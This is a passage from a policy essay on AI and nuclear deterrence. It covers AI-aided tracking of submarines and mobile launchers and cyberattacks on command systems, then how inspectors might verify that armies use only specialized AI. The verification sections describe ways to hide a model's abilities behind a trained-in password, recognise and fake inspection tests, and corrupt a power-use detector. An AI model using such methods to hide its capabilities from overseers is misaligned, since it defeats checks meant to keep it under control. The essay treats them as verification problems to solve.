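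Fearon thinks a near-perfect defense would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and each decoy may use up interceptors. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads, and it would have a 63% chance of stopping them all if the misses were independent. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

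Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities. Fearon also relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States and Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

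### Twelve submarines

Suppose a state has 12 missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54%. To be 95% sure of sinking them all, the attacker needs a 99.6% chance against each.

The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent. If all 12 submarines had the same noisy pump, a sensor that could hear one might hear them all. A single mistake by the attacker about how they patrol might also let several escape. If the attacker knows only that it has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, its chance of sinking all 12 could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. It is 40% if no more than one submarine can escape, and 95% if either all of them escape or none do. Tracking submarines in peacetime would help narrow that range, but the attacker couldn't learn from it what the other crews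 would do after the first submarine was sunk.

Most states keep only some of their submarines at sea. With four on patrol, the attacker's chance of sinking them all rises to 81%, again assuming independence. But if the attacker also has to destroy 100 mobile launchers, with a 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of complete success falls to 30%.

### Finding trucks and submarines

Specialized AI is well suited to much of the search for mobile launchers. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers can get pictures of them to train a detector.

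In most public models of a strike on mobile nuclear launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads. A truck that can drive 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometers an hour after its last sighting. If better tracking and faster weapons cut the time between sighting and impact to 20 minutes, the area shrinks by 89%. But doubling the truck's speed makes the area four times as large, and that doesn't require AI. A defender with much worse AI than the attacker's could do this, and could also use nets over roads and decoy trucks, which are cheap.

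Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum, acoustic and space-based sensors as well as AI. Sanchez found real improvement only from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) were much more worried, warning in *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable".

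New sensors can also help the side that is hiding. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can use them to protect its missile submarines from the vessels hunting them. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect new technology to improve both surveillance and deception. China has an undersea program called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that public information about it is limited and any conclusions are tentative.

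A navy can gain a temporary advantage in tracking submarines, as the US Navy did at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. It was tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Pimpale writes that the US Navy could track almost all of the Soviet missile submarines, but Winter-Levy says its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

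### A century of undersea research

Sanchez's findings concern known technologies, while Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI worry about what AI might help scientists discover. In their scenario, undersea research moves ten times faster from 2030, so by 2040 the field reaches the point planners might otherwise have expected in 2130. The last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines is due to retire about 50 years before 2130.

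One possible advance is a better magnetic sensor. Superconductors can detect the very small magnetic disturbances from a submarine's metal hull, but they must be kept very cold. AI might help find materials that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive has only ten times the range. Still, increasing the range from one kilometer to ten would cut the number of sensors needed to cover 10 million square miles of ocean from about 8 million to about 82,000. A state would then have to build and deploy them, some in waters where its rival could sabotage them.

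The scenario is also one-sided, because faster research could produce quieter machinery and better decoys as well as better sensors. But the side searching for submarines does have an advantage, because it can keep adding new sensors while a submarine's hull has to last for decades.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only some of their submarines at sea, so a surprise attacker would have to find only a few submarines. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order retaliation. AI would have made interceptors so cheap that the attacker could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit to stop any missiles that survived the attack. Pimpale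 estimates that a state could build all this two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI.

This plan makes the search much easier, but it depends on surprise. A rival that noticed 100,000 interceptors going into orbit could send more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons long before the system was ready. Pimpale suggests an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as something like a data center in space, but the disguise would have to last for years, and one good spy could expose it.

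### Attacks on command systems

An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such systems, and also the hardest to assess. This threat is more serious than it was two years ago because general models have succeeded in taking over well-secured networks.

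A successful cyberattack might delay retaliation while missiles destroyed the silos. But the attacker couldn't safely test its software on the real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. Some arrangements for retaliation also work without a functioning headquarters. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

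Fearon adds that states can disconnect command systems from outside networks more thoroughly. A cyberattack on communications would also have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

### Is the search too hard for any computer?

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who also worked on its study of four competitions, argued in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that no computer can be relied on to lift the fog of war. Part of his argument, according to a review of the same title (Lin, 2025), is that sensors fail and enemies plant false reports. An AI needs a theory to decide which reports to ignore, and it can't get that theory from the reports themselves.

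The other part is about computational complexity. Suppose two sensors each report the same 20 objects. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair the reports, but a standard method finds the best pairing almost instantly. With three sensors, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to group the reports, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

If someone found a fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem, computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. "Fast" here means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. Whether such a method exists is known as the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists think none exists, but nobody has proved it.

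The Exponential Time Hypothesis made a stronger claim, that the worst-case time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with n, the number of true-or-false variables. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of values for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n.

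The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves Geist's argument largely intact. Lin describes the argument as resting on worst-case hardness and doesn't mention the hypothesis. The claim that no fast method exists for an NP-hard problem depends on P not equaling NP, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the new result doesn't settle that question. Even a method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would need about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second.

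OpenAI's algorithm offers no practical shortcut either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation does rule out using the hypothesis to argue that the time needed for sensor fusion must grow exponentially.

The complexity argument already had a more serious weakness, which is that an attacker only needs to solve the case it actually faces, and that may be much easier than the worst case. A nearly optimal answer is usually good enough for conventional targeting, but a disarming strike leaves almost no room for error. A method guaranteed to do at least half as well as the best possible one might find only six of 12 submarines.

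The defender can also add decoys, which it can test against its own forces while the attacker has to guess how they work. Geist's point about bad data is therefore the more convincing one. If a decoy plays a perfect recording of a submarine, no algorithm can distinguish the two by sound alone.

### Which threats need general AI?

| Threat | What does most of the work | What general AI could add |
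|---|---|---|
| Tracking mobile launchers | Specialized image and radar models | Clues from documents and past movements |
| Listening for submarines | Specialized sonar models | Faster research on new sensors |
| Distinguishing warheads from decoys | Specialized sensor models | Cheaper interceptor designs |
| Breaking into command networks | General models and agents | Most of the attack |

A limit that allowed only specialized AI would therefore still permit the AI that most directly threatens submarines and mobile launchers. It would restrict cyberattacks on command systems, but would affect research on new sensors only if it also covered laboratories.

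Better tracking could be dangerous even if it never made a disarming strike possible. Suppose a state wants to keep the chance of losing all its submarines at sea below 1%. If an enemy has a 50% chance of sinking each one, independently of the others, the state needs seven at sea. If the enemy's chance rises to 90%, it needs 44. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) similarly warns of arms races, since a state can offset better tracking of its missiles by building more of them. A state that couldn't afford more submarines might instead prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

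## How could inspectors tell that a military system is only specialized?

Suppose two rival states agree that their armed forces may use specialized AI but must keep general models and agents out of the same roles. Each state would want to check that the other was complying. During the Cold War, the superpowers could count missile silos in satellite images, but an AI model is a file of numbers, and a drone looks the same whichever model is on its computer.

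If an army declared that its attack drones carry only a vehicle detector, inspectors would have to check the model on the drone and any model it can call over a network, because the drone could send its pictures to a language model in a data center and receive instructions back. They would also have to check later updates, since a drone can receive new software after it passes inspection.

Headquarters are even harder to check. Staff could use an approved targeting system that contains only specialized models, then type its results into a commercial chatbot on another computer. Inspecting the targeting system wouldn't reveal this.

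### Memory limits

The simplest rule would cap the memory of a weapon's computer. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector | 25 million | 8 | 25 megabytes |
| Small language model | 1 billion | 4 | 500 megabytes |
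| Large specialized image model | 1 billion | 8 | 1 gigabyte |
| Medium-sized language model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 gigabytes |

A cap of 100 megabytes would allow the detector and exclude the 8-billion-parameter language model, which is 160 times that size. But no cap can allow the large image model and exclude the small language model, because the image model needs twice as much memory.

The computer also needs memory for other data. One uncompressed frame of 4K video takes about 25 megabytes, as much as the detector, and one second of video at 30 frames per second takes about 750 megabytes. A drone that needs to store a second of video therefore has enough memory for the small language model.

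Small language models are much less capable than frontier models, so a memory cap that allows them might still serve most of its purpose. That could change as small models improve. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that a fixed limit on computing can work indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep getting more efficient. A memory cap also doesn't restrict models that a drone reaches by radio.

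### Behavioral tests

Inspectors could give a system tasks outside its declared purpose. For example, if a vehicle detector answers a handwritten question in a photograph, it can do more than detect vehicles.

Inspectors learn much less if the system doesn't answer. Its developers could have programmed it to behave like a simple detector until it receives a password. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible passwords of 20 lowercase letters, far too many for inspectors to guess the right one. Baker and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer might recognize a test and fake the result. Behavioral tests are therefore better at catching an army that has misunderstood the rules than one that deliberately breaks them.

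### Inspecting the model itself

Inspectors would learn more from a model's parameters, also called its weights. They could count the parameters and see what kind of output the model produces. An object detector typically produces boxes and labels, while a language model chooses each piece of text from a vocabulary of many thousands. Inspectors could also run the model on their own computer, without the drone's other software. This would bypass a password check in that software, but not one that the developers had trained into the weights. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's abilities by examining its weights alone.

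An army would have good reason to refuse to share its detector's weights, because a rival who had them could copy the detector or design camouflage to fool it. Under managed access, the owner lets inspectors check particular facts without seeing everything else. One way to do this is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips. Both sides first read and approve a test program. The owner then supplies the encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted tests, and only the approved program can read them. It might output only "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to show that the result is genuine.

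Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, but they also expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the hardware. An army might therefore accept confidential testing for a maintenance scheduler long before it did for a missile's targeting software.

Even a perfect test applies only to the file the inspectors received. To link that file to the drones, they can compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one weight. They could then examine one copy thoroughly and compare hashes across the fleet.

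But a dishonest army could program its drones to report the right fingerprint while running a different model. Hardware attestation makes this harder. A chip with a feature called secure boot runs only approved system software, and it can use a secret key that the drone's owner can't read to sign a report of what it is running. If the army's own supplier makes the chip, though, the supplier could build in a way to sign false reports. The drone might also carry a second computer that the chip's report doesn't cover.

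### How many drones should inspectors open?

To find a second computer, inspectors would have to take some drones apart. If a share v of a large fleet breaks the rule and inspectors choose n drones at random, the chance that they miss every violation is (1 − v)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, they therefore need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v)

| Share of drones that break the rule | Drones to inspect |
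|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In a large fleet, the number of drones inspectors must check to detect a given rate of violations hardly depends on the fleet's size. Inspecting 299 drones is enough to detect a 1% violation rate in a fleet of 100,000 or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 drones, which an army could use to attack an airfield or lead a larger swarm. Finding a hidden force of 100 in a fleet of a million would take nearly 30,000 inspections.

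These figures assume that inspectors choose the drones themselves and recognize every violation they see. If they recognized only half, they would need 598 inspections instead of 299 to find a violation present in 1% of the drones.

Inspection results also go out of date with the next software update. The agreement could require inspectors to approve updates before drones install them, but a rival could use this process to delay updates. Even a one-week wait would make a weapon noticeably less effective against an enemy that keeps changing its countermeasures. Inspectors could instead record each update's fingerprint and examine a sample later. An army would accept that more easily, but it would reveal cheating only after the drones had used the new software.

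### Accounting for computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a file. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposes that states account for how their chips are used. A chip can do a limited number of calculations a second, and a few companies make most of the advanced ones. Inspectors could therefore compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. Brundage calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute" and thinks states could reduce it to an acceptable level.

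Suppose a state has 10,000 chips, which provide 900,000 chip-days in 90 days. If its records account for 98% of them, the remaining 18,000 chip-days are equivalent to 200 chips running full time. Two hundred chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they could run at least 200 copies of the 4-gigabyte language model. Small gaps in the records therefore matter much more for a ban on using general models than for a ban on training them.

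Inspectors also need to know whether the declarations are true. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights during training. The owner would keep records of the training, and inspectors could repeat a short stretch of it to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. Baker and colleagues combine this kind of check with network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. They think either method could work with existing chips, but both need more research.

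Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such sensor on an Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the chip's electric current while it was idle or running an already trained model, then used those recordings, with no examples of cheating, to fit a detector that flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

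At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands together. A more serious problem is that the operator can corrupt the recordings of permitted work. The detector's alarm threshold was based on about 28 minutes of these recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to them, the detector missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra false alarms that would have revealed the tampering. The study also used only one chip and a small model.

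Better monitoring still wouldn't show who is using a general model or why. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to check what a data center ran, but not whether that work was allowed. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone can show whether computing is civilian or military. A language model that summarizes contracts for a bank probably draws about the same current as one that summarizes intercepted phone calls for an army.

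Most of these proposals also don't cover the computers in drones and many small offices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI agreements, covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for uses that take thousands of chips for several months, and may not work for small models or small deployments of frontier models.

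### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People who know about a violation can report it, whatever kind of computer it involves. Inspectors could interview engineers and offer whistleblowers protection, and intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most ready to use because they need no new technology. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

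Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If 10 know, it is only 10%. Training a frontier model takes a large staff, but a small team could load an existing model onto a unit's computers, so fewer people would know. A report also has to be credible. Inspectors might need to search a secret base to confirm it, and the army could refuse to let them in or delete the model before they arrived.

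### The dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which predates the recent work on AI chips, gives a general explanation for this kind of difficulty. It compares 24 military technologies, and the attempts to limit them, by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is also widely used, that access exposes many unrelated secrets.

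| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: easiest to limit | Warships: possible with spying or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear material: possible with close inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: the "dead zone" |

Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets by sight. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on the missiles but wanted to inspect Soviet space rockets too, because missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

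By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and the United States refused. The Reagan administration later concluded that inspections close enough to verify such a ban could reveal too much about American satellites, and the talks failed.

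Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. Nuclear inspectors can visit a civilian enrichment plant without learning much about a country's tanks. But an inspector who examined the AI in a targeting system might learn which sensors feed it, what it misses and how the army plans to fight.

The agreement considered here also requires telling specialized AI from general AI within the same army, which their theory doesn't cover. In some cases this is easier than separating military from civilian AI. For example, inspectors could confirm that a 25-megabyte detector is too small to contain a capable language model, without asking what it detects. But they would have to examine weapons and command posts directly, where the secrets are most sensitive.

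Vaynman and Volpe suggest in their later essay that states could make military AI easier to identify by requiring digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. These markers would help inspectors find the systems they should examine, but wouldn't reveal an officer using an unmarked commercial model.

A 2023 article suggests limiting what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. That works poorly for an agreement that allows only specialized military AI. A strike planned with a language model can cause the same damage as one planned by staff, so inspectors may not be able to tell from the damage which kind of planning was used.

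### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the same problem has blocked most arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that it helps a rival win a war, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state gains 5 points by cheating undetected and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 8 points to an honest state, but inspections that thorough would expose secrets worth 12. The state would refuse them even if it never intended to cheat. If a better method reduced the loss from exposed secrets to 3 points, the same state would gain a net 5 points by accepting.

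Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 war because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him, rather than because he had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections.

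Confidential testing is the most promising answer to this trade-off, because it could increase the chance of catching a cheater without revealing much else. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, Mauricio Baker cautiously concluded that enough preparation could reduce the problems of checking large-scale AI development to ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed. States would have to develop secure ways to check chips and start with an incomplete inspection system that they could quickly expand.

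In a 2025 essay, Vaynman and Volpe reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, assuming that inspectors would need to see a model's algorithms and training data. Their objection is much weaker for data centers if confidential testing can give inspectors the information they need without revealing the algorithms or data. It remains strong for weapons, where even the number of drones, their locations and their update schedule may be secret.

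### Banning training or banning use

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate how well states could verify several possible agreements. They judge that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. That would require special monitoring hardware and a shared data center that both sides trust. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. Their ratings use deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that a developer could spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.

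A ban on training new frontier models would be much easier to verify than a ban on fielding general models. A large training run uses thousands of chips for months and involves many people, while a 4-gigabyte language model fits on a memory stick.

A training ban differs from an agreement to keep military AI specialized. The ban would stop companies from developing new civilian models and leave armies free to use every existing general model. If the ban applied only to military training, inspectors would have to determine the purpose of each run. It would also be hard to stop an army from retraining a downloaded model on its own data, because that can take far fewer chips than training a frontier model from scratch.

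Inspectors enforcing a ban on use would have the best chance with large systems in data centers. A version of Maven that served 100,000 people with a frontier model would need a lot of computing power, and thousands of users would know about the model. A dozen planners using a language model on a laptop would be almost impossible to find.

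## Would states accept a limit to specialized military AI?

An agreement can survive imperfect inspections if its members have little to gain by cheating. Several writers have proposed keeping narrow AI and giving up, or at least postponing, the most general kinds. They mainly worry about losing control of superintelligence, so their proposals cover armed forces in much less detail than a military agreement would need to.

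### Tool AI, closed gates and a training ban

In the October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. Under his proposal, countries would develop tool AI at full speed under national safety standards, like those for drugs and aircraft. Companies could not deploy AGI until they had shown that people could control it. Tegmark expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

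The essay has only one sentence on existing military systems, which states that today's "military AI is also tool AI" because military leaders don't want to lose control of their technology. In a separate statement, Tegmark urged the United States to build "game-changing Tool AI that strengthens its industry, science, education, healthcare, and defence".

Tool AI is a broader category than specialized AI, because a general model can also be under human control. Tegmark wrote the essay a month before Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. A language model that summarizes reports for an officer would probably count as tool AI, so Tegmark's rule might not require any change to Maven.

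Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (current version March 2025), he objects to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. By that standard, an army could keep a missile that finds its own target but can do nothing else, and a general chatbot that takes no action by itself.

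*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. It proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training any new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Developers would need inspectors' approval for any training run above 10²² operations.

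No article in the draft exempts armed forces. The draft names self-driving vehicles and medical technology among the activities that could get exceptions, but not weapons. It allows "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors" at sensitive sites, and the commentary says that "intelligence agencies or militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers". The draft authorizes "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence.

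The draft would barely affect specialized weapons. Suppose developers train a missile's detector on 800,000 images, showing it each image 100 times, and each showing takes 300 billion operations. The total is 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/400 of the level at which inspectors get involved. Like other bans on training, the draft would also let armies use existing general models, so ChatGPT could remain in use in Maven.

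### How much detection would be enough?

Suppose a state gains A points by secretly using general AI in its armed forces. If inspectors catch it, it loses that gain and pays a penalty of S points. With a chance of detection p, the state expects cheating to bring it (1 − p)A − pS. It does better to comply once

p > A / (A + S)

Suppose all military AI is worth 100 points to a state, and a state caught cheating loses what it gained plus a penalty of 40. If specialized AI alone provides 90 points, cheating gains the state only 10, and a chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. If specialized AI provides 40, cheating gains 60, and the chance has to exceed 60%. The removal test therefore also measures the temptation to cheat, since a state that cheats gets back whatever it lost by removing its general models.

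Even after inspectors catch a cheater, it may keep some of its gain. For example, its cyber unit might already have stolen a rival's war plans. If the cheater keeps a share k of the gain, the required chance of detection rises to A / ((1 − k)A + S).

| Value of specialized AI alone | Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the cheater keeps nothing | Detection needed if it keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
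| 90 | 10 | 20% | 22% |
| 40 | 60 | 60% | 86% |
| 0 | 100 | 71% | Impossible |

In the bottom row, half the gain is 50 points, which is more than the penalty, so a state gains by cheating even if inspectors are certain to discover it. Other states could threaten a bigger penalty, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore their sanctions. A limit would therefore be hardest to enforce if the strongest claims about AGI are right, which is also when states would have the most reason to want one.

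Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, similarly think an agreement is possible only if nobody can keep a secret advantage for long and the advantage is too small to make cheating extremely dangerous for everyone else. They also assume the rules don't force companies to reveal information that would weaken their countries.

These conditions are easier to meet for some weapons than for others. A small drone gains little from a general model, so even modest inspections might keep general models off drones. Cyber operations rely mostly on general models, which inspectors would struggle to find. An agreement covering every military function would need enough detection to deter cheating in cyber operations, where the temptation is greatest. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of effort, states will still have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled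 weapons, so a narrower agreement looks more realistic.

Governments also have to guess how much they would gain. Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". A government that believed the first claim might want to ban all advanced AI, while one that believed the second would see little need for a treaty.

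### Fear of losing control

Fear of a disaster can make cheating less attractive. Suppose a state's leaders think a secret program to build powerful military agents has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in which their own country would lose 800 points. That expected loss of 40 points reduces their gain from cheating from 60 to 20, and the chance of detection needed to deter them falls from 60% to 33%. If they put the chance of disaster at 7.5%, the expected gain disappears and they would comply without any inspections. Tegmark makes the same point by calling the competition for AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

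This reasoning is weaker if leaders expect their rival to build the dangerous system anyway, because their own restraint would remove only part of the risk. It also applies mainly to AI much more capable than the systems most military offices use. A general can fear superintelligence and still see no danger in a chatbot that fills in travel forms. Fear of losing control is therefore a better argument for not developing more powerful models than for removing existing ones from headquarters.

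Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, compares the proposed coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent shared threat. The comparison works only if American and Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence itself as the threat, and at present each side seems more worried about the other.

### The leader has more to lose

The state with the best general models would give up more than its rival. Suppose general AI is worth 60 points to the United States and 50 to China, and each side's gain is the other's loss. The United States is then 10 points ahead without an agreement. It would lose that lead by signing one, so to accept, it would have to value the reduced risk of accidents and war at more than 10 points.

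Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American leaders could reasonably want to keep even a six-month lead in cyber operations.

Under a limit to specialized AI, the competition might also depend more on how many drones, sensors and guidance modules each side could make. Russia and Ukraine both import most of the cable for their fiber-optic drones from China, so American officials might suspect that the limit favored China. Chinese officials could suspect that it favored the United States, since American companies could keep improving their civilian models and hand them to the Pentagon if war broke out.

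### Weapons that states have given up

States have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they considered extremely useful. In the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, five powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the leading navies scrapped dozens of large warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty preserved the American and British lead, which made it easier for them to accept, but Japan came to resent its lower rank and announced in 1934 that it would leave. Navies had meanwhile competed to build cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. An AI agreement could similarly try to preserve a ratio of computing power, but a useful amount of AI is much harder to define than battleship tonnage.

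Missile defense, for example, seemed to add little. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defensive sites each, and later to one. Either side could overwhelm a larger defense by building more missiles, so both would have spent a great deal for little extra safety. Satellites could also spot the large radars that such a defense required. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted protection against smaller arsenals such as North Korea's. Estimates of general AI's value change much faster, so a government that signed willingly could want to leave a year later.

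The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because its leaders thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. The first senior scientist to defect and describe the program did so in 1989, about 15 years after the expansion began. If 10,000 people knew and only one reported it in that time, each person's chance of doing so was about 1 in 150,000 a year. Whistleblowers might be just as rare in a closed military AI program.

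Some agreements have left out what inspectors couldn't check. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly cover military data centers and leave out laptops.

A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies can still use lasers for other purposes, such as guiding bombs. Limiting armies to specialized AI would be harder, because governments would have to give up general AI agents, which can do almost anything, rather than one cruel use of a technology.

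*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons as perhaps the closest precedent for limiting frontier AI. START was to last 15 years, with an option to extend, and a member could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. MIRI's draft has no end date. Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

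That exit clause might be too harsh for a government to accept. But a limit on military use alone would be easy to reverse, because civilian companies would still have general models. Rebuilding a scrapped battleship took years, while the Pentagon needed only months to replace Claude with other models on most of its classified networks. Easy reversal makes joining less risky, but it also lets either side abandon the limit early in a major war.

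### A cartel of AI leaders

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one or two governments can control AI, since many countries and companies can build it. They propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would agree on watermarks or other markers for military AI. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that adopted the same standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly requires safeguards on civilian nuclear exports. It barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, when India won a disputed exemption.

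They think companies would join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and could require suppliers to meet the cartel's standards. Companies also fear exclusion. American chemical firms faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention shut them out of regulated markets. Governments can also do work that companies can't. For example, customs agencies enforce the Kimberley Process, an agreement against trade in conflict diamonds.

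Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about an agreement led by the United States and China. They point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Vaynman and Volpe see no such choke points in AI and cite DeepSeek's success despite American restrictions on chips. The disagreement matters mainly for a ban on training, because militaries can run small existing models without advanced chips.

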